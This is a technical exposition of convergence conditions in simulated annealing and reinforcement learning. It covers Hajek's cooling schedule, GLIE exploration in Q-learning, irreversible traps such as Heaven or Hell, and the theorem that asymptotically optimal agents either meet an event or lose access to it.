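Some optimisation methods deliberately reduce the chances of some random moves over time. Suppose each of finitely many states has a value, and the aim is to find the state with the lowest value. A search that moves only to neighbours with lower values gets trapped at the first local minimum it reaches, a state that no neighbour improves on although a better state exists elsewhere.

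Simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 1983 and Černý in 1985, allows some uphill moves. It imitates the slow cooling of a solid, which settles into a state of low energy. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, describe the method, which repeats four steps:

1. Pick a neighbour of the current state at random.
2. If the neighbour costs no more than the current state, move there.
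3. If it costs more, by an amount Δ, move there with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), and otherwise stay.
4. Lower the temperature *T* according to a schedule set in advance.

A climb of 2 units succeeds with probability 0.37 at temperature 2, but with probability 0.02 at temperature 0.5.

If the temperature stayed fixed, the probability of finding the search in a given state would settle to a value proportional to exp(−cost/*T*), as long as the search can get from any state to any other and is as likely to propose a move as its reverse. At temperature 1, a state is 2.7 times as likely as one that costs 1 unit more, and at temperature 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. At a low temperature, the search therefore ends up almost always in the lowest-cost states, but it may take extremely long to get there because it rarely moves to a higher-cost state. Gradual cooling is a compromise that lets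 the search move more freely at first and then favors low-cost states more strongly as the temperature falls.

### Hajek's condition

How slow the cooling must be depends on the depth of the local minima. The depth of a local minimum is the least height the search must climb above it to reach a lower state. Hajek's *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988) proves that under the schedule *T*(*t*) = *c*/log(1 + *t*), the probability of being in a global minimum goes to 1 exactly when *c* is at least the depth of the deepest local minimum.

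The divergence test explains most of this. A climb out of a local minimum of depth *d* may take several uphill steps, but their probabilities multiply to about exp(−*d*/*T*). Inserting the schedule gives

exp(−*d* × log(1 + *t*)/*c*) = (1 + *t*)^(−*d*/*c*).

These chances add up to infinity exactly when *d*/*c* is at most 1, so the search is certain to escape the local minimum if *c* is at least *d*. Each escape can lead to a state with a lower objective value, and since there are finitely many states, a chain of escapes leads to a global minimum. If *c* is smaller than *d*, the search may stay in the local minimum forever.

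Take three states in a row: a left valley with cost 1, a ridge with cost 3 and a right valley with cost 0. The left valley has depth 2. With *c* = 2, a search that starts there at time 1 climbs the ridge with probability 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, which is the first case above. With *c* = 1, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which is the second case, so half of all searches never leave the left valley.

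The search can also leave the right valley, but that takes a climb of 3 units instead of 2. With *c* = 2 the chance of doing so is (1 + *t*)^(−3/2), which becomes tiny compared with the chance of coming back, so the probability of being on the left goes to zero. For larger landscapes, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis approximate the schedule with one that holds the temperature at 1/*k* for about exp(*kc*) steps. If there is a single global minimum and the deepest local minimum has depth *d*, the search needs about exp(*kd*) steps to settle at that temperature. As *k* grows, the ratio of available steps to needed steps therefore increases if *c* is above *d* and decreases if *c* is below *d*. The borderline case *c* = *d* needs Hajek's more precise argument.

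Hajek's theorem concerns convergence in probability, which is weaker than convergence with probability one. In the example with *c* = 3, the chances of leaving the right valley are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the search returns to the left valley infinitely often, though more and more rarely. This does little harm if the program records the best state it has visited, since one visit to a global minimum is then enough. *Balance of Recurrence Order in Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains* (Connors and Kumar, 1988) determines how slow the cooling must be for the search to visit a global minimum with probability one.

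Similar conditions hold in continuous landscapes. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) derives one for a loss function used in machine learning. In that setting, cooling faster than a critical logarithmic rate can leave the process in a poor local minimum with positive probability. All these results assume that the landscape stays the same during the search.

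### Why practitioners cool faster

Under Hajek's schedule, halving the temperature means squaring the number of steps. A search that has reached some temperature after a thousand steps needs a million to reach half of it and a trillion to reach a quarter. Robini (2012) writes in *Theoretically Grounded Acceleration Techniques for Simulated Annealing* that a search with *c* large enough for the theorem usually doesn't get cold in any reasonable time, while one with *c* small enough to be practical gets stuck in poor local minima.

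Raising the ridge in the example to a cost of 21 shows how weak the guarantee can be. The left valley now has depth 20, so *c* must be at least 20. With *c* = 20, the probability of being on the left falls roughly like (1 + *t*)^(−1/20) and takes more than 10^40 steps to reach 1 per cent, even though the landscape has only three states. If the search remembers the best state it has visited, the chance that it has not found the lowest-cost state falls to 1 per cent in on the order of ten thousand steps. A random walk that ignores costs but remembers the best state needs only 14 steps.

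Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the same point more generally. At any fixed temperature, even an infinite one, the probability of never having visited a global minimum falls exponentially with time, whereas the bound for logarithmic cooling falls only as a power of time. They call such results "largely irrelevant" in practice, because the constants are often larger than the number of states. The analysis can't even show that annealing is better than checking every state.

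Most successful applications use exponential (or geometric) cooling, which multiplies the temperature by a constant slightly below 1 at each step. This schedule would fail the divergence test badly if continued forever, but real runs are finite. Robini justifies it with results by Catoni for a fixed number of steps, *N*. With an exponential schedule tuned to *N*, the probability of not ending at a global minimum falls roughly like *N*^(−1/*D*), and no cooling schedule achieves a better exponent. *D* is the difficulty of the landscape, the largest ratio of a state's depth to its excess cost over the global minimum. Exponential cooling makes better use of a limited number of steps, but this probability still falls very slowly in the example with the high ridge, where *D* is 20.

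Annealing has a mixed record in practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarise tests by Johnson and colleagues, who used geometric cooling on several standard problems. Annealing beat the best traditional methods by at most about 5 per cent, for the same computing time, at dividing a network into two parts with few links between them. It consistently did worse than the specialised Lin–Kernighan algorithm at finding a short round trip through many cities. In another comparison, the choice among three cooling schedules changed solution quality by up to 10 per cent. *Application and Performance Assessment of Annealing Methods for Electrostatic-Energy-Based Configuration Search* (2026), a study of mixed crystals, found that whether linear or geometric cooling was faster depended on the size of the system.

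Software now tends to let users choose the cooling schedule. *A Metaheuristic Optimization Framework for Discrete Optimization under Strict Time Limits* (2026) offers exponential cooling, a "slow" logarithmic schedule and a "fast" schedule in which the temperature falls like 1/*t*. Under the fast schedule, the chance of accepting a given uphill move shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the chances have a finite sum and escape is not certain.

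The temperature can also be held constant. Robini notes that such a search can do about as well as annealing if the temperature is right, but there is no general way to choose it. *Escaping Local Minima* (2026) gives exact formulas for the expected escape time at constant temperature in simple landscapes, where it depends on the width and slope of the valley as well as the temperature.

Restarting or reheating the search can restore chances of escape lost to cooling. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) develops restarts for continuous landscapes. The program behind *Generation of Photonic Graph States with minimal number of quantum emitters* (2026) uses geometric cooling with optional reheating, which occasionally multiplies the temperature by a factor. If reheating continued forever and always returned the search to at least some fixed temperature for long enough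 to climb out, each round would have at least a fixed chance of escape, and escape would be certain. But if the cooling between rounds more than cancels the reheating, the peak temperatures fall geometrically and the chances of escape again have a finite sum.

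## Exploration in learning agents: trying every action again and again

Simulated annealing can evaluate a state before moving there. A learning agent sees only the reward of the action it has just taken, so it has to create its own recurring opportunities by retrying actions that look bad. Many convergence proofs in reinforcement learning assume that it does so forever.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

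Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.8. A greedy learner tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.2, B gives nothing on its first try. B's average is then 0 against A's 0.5, so the learner never tries B again. It gets 0.3 less per play, on average, than it would from B, and it can't discover the mistake because it has stopped collecting evidence about B.

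Even after a lucky first try, the learner may abandon B, because it does so as soon as B's zeros outnumber its ones. The lead of ones over zeros is a random walk that goes up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2, so it falls below its starting point at some time with probability 0.2/0.8. If the learner resolves ties in favour of B, it therefore ends up playing A forever in a quarter of all runs. Averaged over all runs, regret grows by about 0.075 per play in the long run, so it is not sublinear.

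A learner that picks an option at random in one play out of ten avoids this. It tries B infinitely often with probability one, B's average approaches 0.8, and eventually it chooses A only when exploring. But half of its random plays still go to A, so it loses 0.015 per play on average, forever. To eliminate that loss, the learner must explore less and less often without ever stopping.

### Q-learning and its conditions

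In an environment with several states, the value of an action also depends on where it leads. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*. The entry estimates the total future reward if the agent takes *a* in *s* and acts optimally afterwards, where a reward *k* steps ahead counts only γ^*k* times as much, for some discount factor γ below 1. When the agent takes *a* in *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in *s*′, it changes one entry:

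new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (*r* + γ × the highest Q(*s*′, *b*) over all actions *b*)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards the new sample. As *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) states the convergence theorem, the table converges to the true optimal values with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and three further conditions hold:

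- The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity.
- For each pair, the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the infinite visits as serving identification, since the agent cannot find out what an action is worth without trying it. A few tries are not enough, because each sample includes the agent's estimate for the next state, which may still be wrong. Discounting gradually removes such errors. If γ is 0.9 and no entry is off by more than 10, the samples are off by at most 9 on average. After enough updates of every pair, the largest error falls to about 9, then about 8.1, and so on. If the agent stops updating one pair, that pair's error stays and distorts the estimates for any actions that lead to its state.

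Because the learning rates sum to infinity, the weight of the agent's initial guess shrinks to zero. After *n* updates of a pair, that weight is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α*ₙ*), the product from the divergence test. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, the weight would never fall below one half.

The condition on the squares ensures that the noise averages out. With a constant rate of 0.1, an estimate of option B's payoff would keep fluctuating around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, however long the agent played. A rate of 1/*n* at the *n*th update satisfies both conditions on the rates, and for a single payoff, the estimate is then the average of the observations so far.

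The learning rates can't make up for missing visits. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that a pair's sum of rates grows only when the agent visits that pair, so the sum stays finite under any schedule if the pair gets only finitely many visits. The paper therefore excludes environments where the agent could circulate forever within a group of non-final states, since it might then visit pairs outside the group only finitely many times.

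*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) gives a formal, machine-checkable proof that Q-learning converges. For independent samples, the result holds for all positive learning rates that satisfy the two conditions on the sums.

### Exploring less and less without stopping

An agent that chooses all its actions at random forever can satisfy the theorem. It learns the right table and never uses it. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, asked how an agent can also come to act well while it learns. They call a way of choosing actions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if it has two properties:

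- In every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often.
- With probability one, its choices become greedy in the limit, meaning that the chance of an action that looks inferior goes to zero.

If a GLIE agent uses Q-learning and the conditions of the theorem hold, both its table and its behaviour become optimal in the limit. A purely greedy agent generally does not keep trying every action, although Singh and colleagues note that greedy learners had produced some impressive results, including the best backgammon program of the time. Backgammon may suit greedy learners because the dice keep producing new positions even when the learner does not explore.

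One GLIE schedule sets the probability of a random action in state *s* to *c*/*n*(*s*), where *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s* so far and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *m* actions, each has a probability of at least *c*/(*m* × *n*(*s*)) at every visit. These probabilities add up to infinity if the visits never end, so the agent takes each action infinitely often. The divergence test still applies even though the choices are not independent, since every outcome changes the table and so affects later choices. The schedule counts visits instead of time steps so that the probability of exploring in a rarely visited state doesn't fall between visits.

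Such exploration is infrequent. With *c* = 0.9, a learner that abandons option B after one bad payoff explores B only about six more times, on average, in its first million plays.

Singh and colleagues also analyse Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*). They set the temperature to *T* = *C*/log *n*(*s*), where *C* is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in the state, so the worst-looking action is 1/*n*(*s*) times as likely as the best-looking one. This is essentially Hajek's cooling schedule, with the gap between estimates in place of the depth of a local minimum.

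GLIE guarantees nothing about states that the agent stops visiting, so Singh and colleagues assume a communicating environment, in which some choice of actions leads from any state to any other. Suppose that the agent visits only one group of states infinitely often. Because the environment is communicating, some state in the group has an action that leads outside it with positive probability. Under GLIE, the agent takes that action infinitely often, so it also leaves the group infinitely often. There are finitely many states outside, so the agent visits at least one of them infinitely often, which contradicts the definition of the group. In an environment that isn't communicating, this argument fails, and an agent that goes through a one-way door may never correct its estimates for the rooms it left.

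Exploration can also change which action is best. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, in which one action leads to a state where the agent can make a heavily penalized mistake. Without exploration, this action is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If the agent explores half of the time, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, because it sometimes makes the mistake. Q-learning always estimates the values that apply without exploration. A related method, SARSA, bases its samples on the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the effects of exploration. Under a GLIE schedule those effects vanish and SARSA also converges to the optimum, but the agent adapts more and more slowly. If it never stopped exploring, it could stay adaptable, but it would never act fully optimally.

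### Cycle detection and fairness

The requirement to try every action infinitely often resembles strong fairness, except that the agent must satisfy it through its own choices. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, point out that such conditions are known as fairness conditions in the theory of concurrent processes. They study a very simple learner that has to find its way to a reward. An action may have several outcomes, but the model assigns them no probabilities.

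The learner stores one action for each state and follows these rules:

1. On the first visit to a state in the current trial, take the stored action.
2. On a repeat visit, take any action and store it in place of the old one.
3. On reaching the reward, end the trial, forget which states were visited and keep the stored actions.

A repeat visit shows that the learner has gone round in a cycle, so it tries something else.

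The main theorem concerns reducible tasks. The first layer contains all the goal states, where some action earns the reward. Each later layer adds every state with an action whose possible outcomes *all* lie in the layers so far. The task is reducible if the layers eventually include every state. The example below lists the actions in a task with three states, where the learner starts in state 1 and both actions in state 3 earn the reward.

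| State | Action *a* leads to | Action *b* leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 3 |

State 3 is the first layer. State 2 is added next because *b* is certain to lead to 3, and then state 1 is added because *b* is certain to lead to 2.

Reducibility alone does not ensure that the learner settles on a solution. Suppose it starts with *a* stored everywhere. In the first trial, *a* leads from state 1 back to 1. The learner switches to *b* and moves to 2, and *a* takes it from there to 3. In the next trial, it follows *b* from 1 to 2, but this time *a* leads from 2 back to 1. In state 1, the learner switches to *a* and reaches 3. State 1 now has *a* stored again, so the two trials can alternate forever. If they do, the learner never settles on an action for state 1, even though every trial ends in a reward.

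The fairness assumption excludes this run. A configuration consists of the current state, the stored actions and the set of states visited in the trial. If a configuration occurs infinitely often before the end of a trial, every combination of a permitted action and a possible outcome must follow it infinitely often. In the second trial above, the learner could choose *b* again when it returns to state 1. That would take it back to 2, where it could discover that *b* leads straight to the reward. The learner has this chance infinitely often in the alternating run but never takes it.

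Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that every fair run of a reducible task converges, meaning that every trial ends in a reward and the learner eventually stops changing its stored actions. A trial cannot visit a goal state infinitely often, because every visit after the first allows any action, so by fairness the learner eventually takes a rewarding one, which ends the trial. Nor can it visit a state in the next layer infinitely often, because fairness would then make it take the action that leads to a goal state infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each further layer, so every trial must end. A similar argument shows that the stored actions settle. From then on, no trial takes more steps than there are states, but the theorem does not bound how long the learning takes.

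Fairness can't make a learner try actions that its algorithm rules out. In a second example, the learner starts in state 1, where action *a* leads to state 2 and action *b* leads straight to the reward state. In state 2, both actions may lead either to the reward state or back to state 2. If the learner starts with *a* stored in state 1, it never tries *b*, because it never returns to state 1 within a trial. It passes through state 2 in every trial and, in a fair run, loops there infinitely often. Taking *b* in state 1 is a perfect solution, and a GLIE agent would try it infinitely often.

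### Goals that no bad start can spoil

Ameloot and Van den Bussche's learner returns to a start state after each reward. Without such resets, an early mistake could permanently prevent a learner from meeting its goal. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) therefore consider only absolute liveness properties in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. A property is absolutely live if some run satisfies it and adding any finite beginning to such a run always gives another run that satisfies it.

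A property is a liveness property if every finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. It is absolutely live if any run that satisfies it still does so after any finite history is added before it. "The walker eventually passes the gate" is absolutely live. "The gate is open at the start, or the walker eventually passes" is a liveness property but not absolutely live, because a run in which the gate starts open and the walker never passes satisfies it, but no longer does if an earlier moment with the gate shut is added.

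Long-run average reward suits such goals because the rewards from any finite number of early steps don't affect it, whereas discounting gives early steps the most weight. Kazemi and colleagues turn a goal into rewards using an automaton that follows the run and marks certain steps as progress. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each marked step, and the goal is met if there are infinitely many of them.

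The automaton can create a trap that does not exist in the environment. For example, the goal might be that a lamp eventually stays on forever or stays off forever. The automaton that Kazemi and colleagues use for this goal must choose one of the two outcomes and cannot switch afterwards. The combination of environment and automaton is then not communicating, even if the environment is. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that, at a penalty, returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. This makes the combined system communicating again, because the agent can go back to where it started, reset the automaton and reach any other combination from there.

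The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Among policies that depend only on the current combined state, those that reset forever do so with at least some positive long-run frequency *p*, so a penalty above 1/*p* makes their average reward negative. A policy that stops resetting earns at least zero. The best policy therefore resets only finitely often, and if the goal is achievable, the run after the last reset satisfies it, and by absolute liveness the whole run does too.

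A learning method called differential Q-learning then converges to a policy that achieves the goal with the highest possible probability, which in a communicating environment is either 0 or 1. Convergence still requires the agent to update every state-action pair infinitely often. The right penalty also depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know; in the experiments, it ranged from 1 to 150. And failures that become rarer and rarer can leave the average unchanged. If the goal is to stay in one state forever, a policy with unlimited memory can reset after one step there, then after two more, then three, and still get the highest possible average without ever meeting the goal.

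Kazemi and colleagues tested each method on each task without resetting the environment, trying 200 random settings with 10 million training steps per setting. Two earlier methods failed with every setting on many of the tasks, while the new method succeeded with at least one setting on every task. With resets, the earlier methods also learned to meet the goals, sometimes faster than the new method and sometimes more slowly.

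### Events too rare for the schedule

All these guarantees assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent recognises which one it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers much more general environments, where simple exploration schedules can fail. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* may never learn about something that appears only at exponentially spaced times.

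Suppose that an unusual action pays off only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that the agent observes nothing that distinguishes those steps from the others. Its chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. By the divergence test, it may miss every one of them, with a probability of about 29 per cent. With probability one, it explores at only finitely many of them.

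Making the exploration rate decay more slowly doesn't solve the problem. For any rate that goes to zero, one can pick moments so far apart that the rate is below 1/2 at the first, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, and the agent will almost surely explore at only finitely many of them. With a constant rate it would explore at infinitely many, but exploration would keep reducing its reward forever. Basing the rate on visit counts doesn't help if these moments look like all the others. It also doesn't help if the clock is part of the state, because the agent then never visits the same state twice. According to Cohen and colleagues, strategies that explore according to how much the agent expects to learn are among the few known methods for such general environments.

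### State spaces without end

Q-learning can fail when there are infinitely many states, even if the rules of the environment never change. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (Ayesta, Foss and colleagues, 2025) studies a dispatcher who sends each incoming job to one of two queues. The state is the pair of queue lengths. In the paper's simulations, 1.5 jobs arrive per unit of time. While both queues have jobs, queue 1 completes 0.1 jobs per unit of time and queue 2 completes 0.35. When one queue is empty, the other completes 10.8.

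The "green" action sends 80 per cent of jobs to queue 1. Queue 2 then receives 0.3 jobs per unit of time, less than it can handle, so it empties regularly and the fast rate clears queue 1. Always choosing green therefore keeps the system stable. The "red" action sends 45 per cent of jobs to queue 1, which overloads both queues, so always choosing it makes them grow without limit.

A Q-learning agent has no data on a state it has never visited. If its initial estimates are equal, it picks each action there with probability one half, so queue 2 receives about 0.56 jobs per unit of time and both queues tend to grow. As they grow, the agent reaches more new states, where the same thing happens. Ayesta and colleagues prove that, if the initial probability of red lies in a certain range, there is a positive probability that the agent never returns to short queues. The agent then visits each state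 only finitely many times, so the convergence theorem does not apply. Their proof covers constant learning rates and a cost that depends only on the change in queue length. Simulations suggest that decreasing rates do not help, even though they satisfy both conditions on the sums.

In another of their examples, exploration causes the instability. A single server works on one of two queues at a time, and it works much faster when the other queue is empty. Always giving priority to the same queue is stable, whichever queue it is, because that queue empties regularly and the server can then clear the other at the fast rate. But an agent has to keep switching between the two policies to compare them, which can leave both queues busy, and the server cannot keep up with both at the slow rate. Ayesta and colleagues conclude that such an agent needs a good initial policy, and that finding one systematically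 still needs research.

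## Environments where a mistake cannot be undone

The guarantees for Q-learning and similar algorithms assume that the agent can return to a state as often as it needs to. Suppose the agent faces two gates that look the same from outside, one leading to a garden and the other to a pit, and each locks permanently once the agent goes through. The agent can learn which is which only by going through one of them, and then it can't go back to choose the other.

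### Heaven or Hell

Hutter gave a formal version of this choice in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The agent is in one of two environments and doesn't know which. In the first, action α leads to "hell", where every reward is 0, and action β leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1. In the second, α leads to heaven and β to hell. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this example to show that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general.

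Let *q* be the probability that the agent's first action is α. Nothing it does later makes any difference, so its expected regret after *m* steps is

- *q* × *m* in the first environment, and
- (1 − *q*) × *m* in the second.

The two regrets add up to *m*, so at least one is *m*/2 or more, and every policy has regret that grows in proportion to *m* in at least one of the two environments. An agent that always starts with α loses everything in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent that flips a coin still loses either everything or nothing in any single run, but its expected regret is *m*/2 in both environments, or 5,000 after 10,000 steps, and no other policy has a better worst-case expected regret.

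*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the dilemma behind the example. An untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

The difficulty comes from the mistake being irreversible, not from the number of options. In another of Hutter's examples, one of a very large number *N* of actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. An agent may have to try *N* − 1 wrong actions before it finds the right one, but after that it never needs to make another mistake, so its regret stays below *N* however long it plays. Heaven or Hell has only two actions, but a single mistake loses *m* in reward.

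Regret also depends on what information the benchmark policy has. Suppose that a fair coin flip inside the environment determines, after the agent has acted, which action leads to heaven. The agent's prospects are no better than before, but its regret is now zero, because there is only one environment and even the best policy for it earns *m*/2 on average. Regret measures what an agent loses through ignorance of its environment, not through bad luck within it, so the modeller has to decide which uncertainty to treat as ignorance and which as chance.

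A mistake that takes very long to undo is almost as bad as a trap. Leike quotes a bound by Auer and colleagues for environments with *S* states and *A* actions in which the agent can get from any state to any other in *d* steps on average. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after *t* steps is at most *d* × *S* × √(*A* × *t*). With 10 states, 2 actions and a *d* of 1,000, this bound drops below *t* only after 200 million steps. Until then it is useless, because regret cannot exceed *t* when rewards are between 0 and 1.

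### Judging an agent from where it stands

No agent can guarantee low regret in general, so one might settle for a weaker guarantee. Hutter proposed counting the wrong first choice as a single error instead of *m* lost rewards. He thought this fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) later gave two definitions with a similar aim.

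The value of a policy at time *t* is the expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of the agent's policy, and let *V*\*(*t*) be the highest value any policy could achieve from the agent's position at time *t*.

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if *V*\*(*t*) − *V*(*t*) goes to zero.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences over the first *t* steps goes to zero.

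The agent must achieve this in every environment of some stated class, and with probability one if chance is involved. In a bandit problem, an agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the better lever at all other steps, is weakly but not strongly optimal. It makes infinitely many mistakes, but the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero.

The best possible value and the agent's value both start from the position that the agent has actually reached. In hell both are 0, so the difference between them is 0. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, and in Heaven or Hell *every* agent is strongly asymptotically optimal from the second step on.

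Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it seems unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues object that such a standard is unsuitable when the stakes are high, because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The standard seems reasonable for measuring whether an agent has learned to use the options it still has, but it does not take the crash into account.

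One of the two standards implies the other when mistakes can be repaired. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the loss from following even the worst policy up to time *t*, before switching to the best one, shrinks as *t* grows. He proves that, in a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected shortfall *V*\*(*t*) − *V*(*t*) goes to zero also has sublinear regret. The proof assumes some conditions on discounting, including that the agent's planning horizon grows more slowly than *t*.

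### A forgiving standard that is hard to meet

An agent can fall into any trap and still be asymptotically optimal, but asymptotic optimality is hard to achieve in *all* computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. If an agent's policy is a deterministic program, some environment can include a copy of it and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the agent is about to take. The agent then gets 0 forever, while any other choice would have given it 1.

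Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, given any computable way of discounting. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run would noticeably lower its value. Now consider another environment that is the same except that, after the agent has stopped, a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it never notices the difference and keeps getting 1/2.

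Random exploration overcomes this obstacle because an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping, as GLIE agents do. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an idealised agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with chance events, as long as it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

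### The agent that must try everything

A small example shows the downside of this achievement. A walker can stay put for a reward of 1/2 per step, or press a button. Pressing it brings a reward of 1 per step forever in environment A, and 0 forever in environment B. The walker cannot tell which environment it is in until it presses the button.

A walker who never presses the button is not asymptotically optimal in A, because the shortfall stays at 1/2. A walker who is asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore press the button in A with probability one. A and B are indistinguishable until the walker presses the button, so the same walker also presses it in B with probability one and ends up in hell, yet counts as optimal there.

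Cohen and colleagues prove a far more general result of this kind in their paper on curiosity. It concerns events, which can be any outcome of a run, such as "the walker falls off the bridge". An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are

- a recognisable situation that occurs infinitely often (a program must be able to tell from the history whether the agent is in it),
- a plan that a program could carry out,
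- a number of steps *k*, and
- a probability ε greater than zero,

such that following the plan for *k* steps from that situation always has a chance greater than ε of bringing the event about. A walker who crosses a bridge every day, and who could climb over the railing each time, has this kind of access to falling off. If an event is not accessible infinitely often, Cohen and colleagues say that it becomes inaccessible.

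Their theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value does not approach 1. This allows the agent to get the maximum reward infinitely often, but rules out its getting almost the maximum at almost every step from some time on. An agent whose value was already close to 1 could stop exploring with little loss.

The central lemma is that, under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof is easiest to follow for a single action.

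1. Suppose that the agent takes the action on the bridge exactly a million times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the bridge.
2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent takes the action there for the million-and-first time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal in it.
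3. In the second environment, one more try would have a value of 1 every time the agent is on the bridge. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some fixed amount.
4. The agent never makes that try, so it never sees any difference between the two environments. In the second one the shortfall never closes, which contradicts the requirement in step 2.

For a longer plan, the proof is by induction. If the agent completes all but the last step infinitely often, the same argument shows that it also takes the last step infinitely often.

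If an event is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often, each time with a chance of success above ε, so the event happens with probability one. This proves the theorem that, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event that the agent is destroyed. With probability one, the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses its recurring opportunities to be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose those opportunities only by losing most of its abilities. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which the dangerous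 situation must occur in a positive share of all steps.

The proof also applies to events that aren't disasters, such as passing the gate. A strongly optimal walker therefore passes the gate unless passing becomes inaccessible. This conditional liveness guarantee suits a gate that may shut for good. But the theorem doesn't determine which event comes first. If the walker falls off the bridge on the way, passing the gate becomes inaccessible and the guarantee no longer applies.

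Trying everything, like the endless visits that Q-learning requires, is a kind of strong fairness that the agent must satisfy through its own choices. It is stricter than ordinary strong fairness because it also covers sequences of actions, so it rules out the run *ababab*…, in which *a* never happens twice in a row. Trying everything helps a designer who wants good outcomes to be inevitable, but it also makes accessible bad outcomes inevitable unless something makes them unreachable first.

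Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more serious because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Its proof relies on environments where an action fails a million times and then brings permanent bliss. Most people would dismiss this possibility, and an agent that is allowed to dismiss it can stop trying the action.

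A smaller class of environments is not necessarily safer. The button example has only two environments, yet the walker still has to press the button. In the class of all environments with finitely many visible states and no chance events, the agent needs only one try to learn what an action does in a given state, but that try can be fatal. To avoid the danger, the agent needs either grounds for excluding environments like A or a safe way to tell A from B.

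Another option is to give up asymptotic optimality. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability for each possible environment, updates these probabilities on what it observes, and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. If it assigns environment A a probability of 5 per cent, pressing the button is worth 0.05 and staying put is worth 0.5, so it never presses. In A this agent loses half of the possible reward forever. That loss seems acceptable because the same policy avoids hell in the other 95 per cent of cases.

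Such agents may stop exploring even when there is no danger. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and it discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth about 0.59, so it is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never give one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, less than the sure 0.5, so the agent never tries again and will not find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 5,000.

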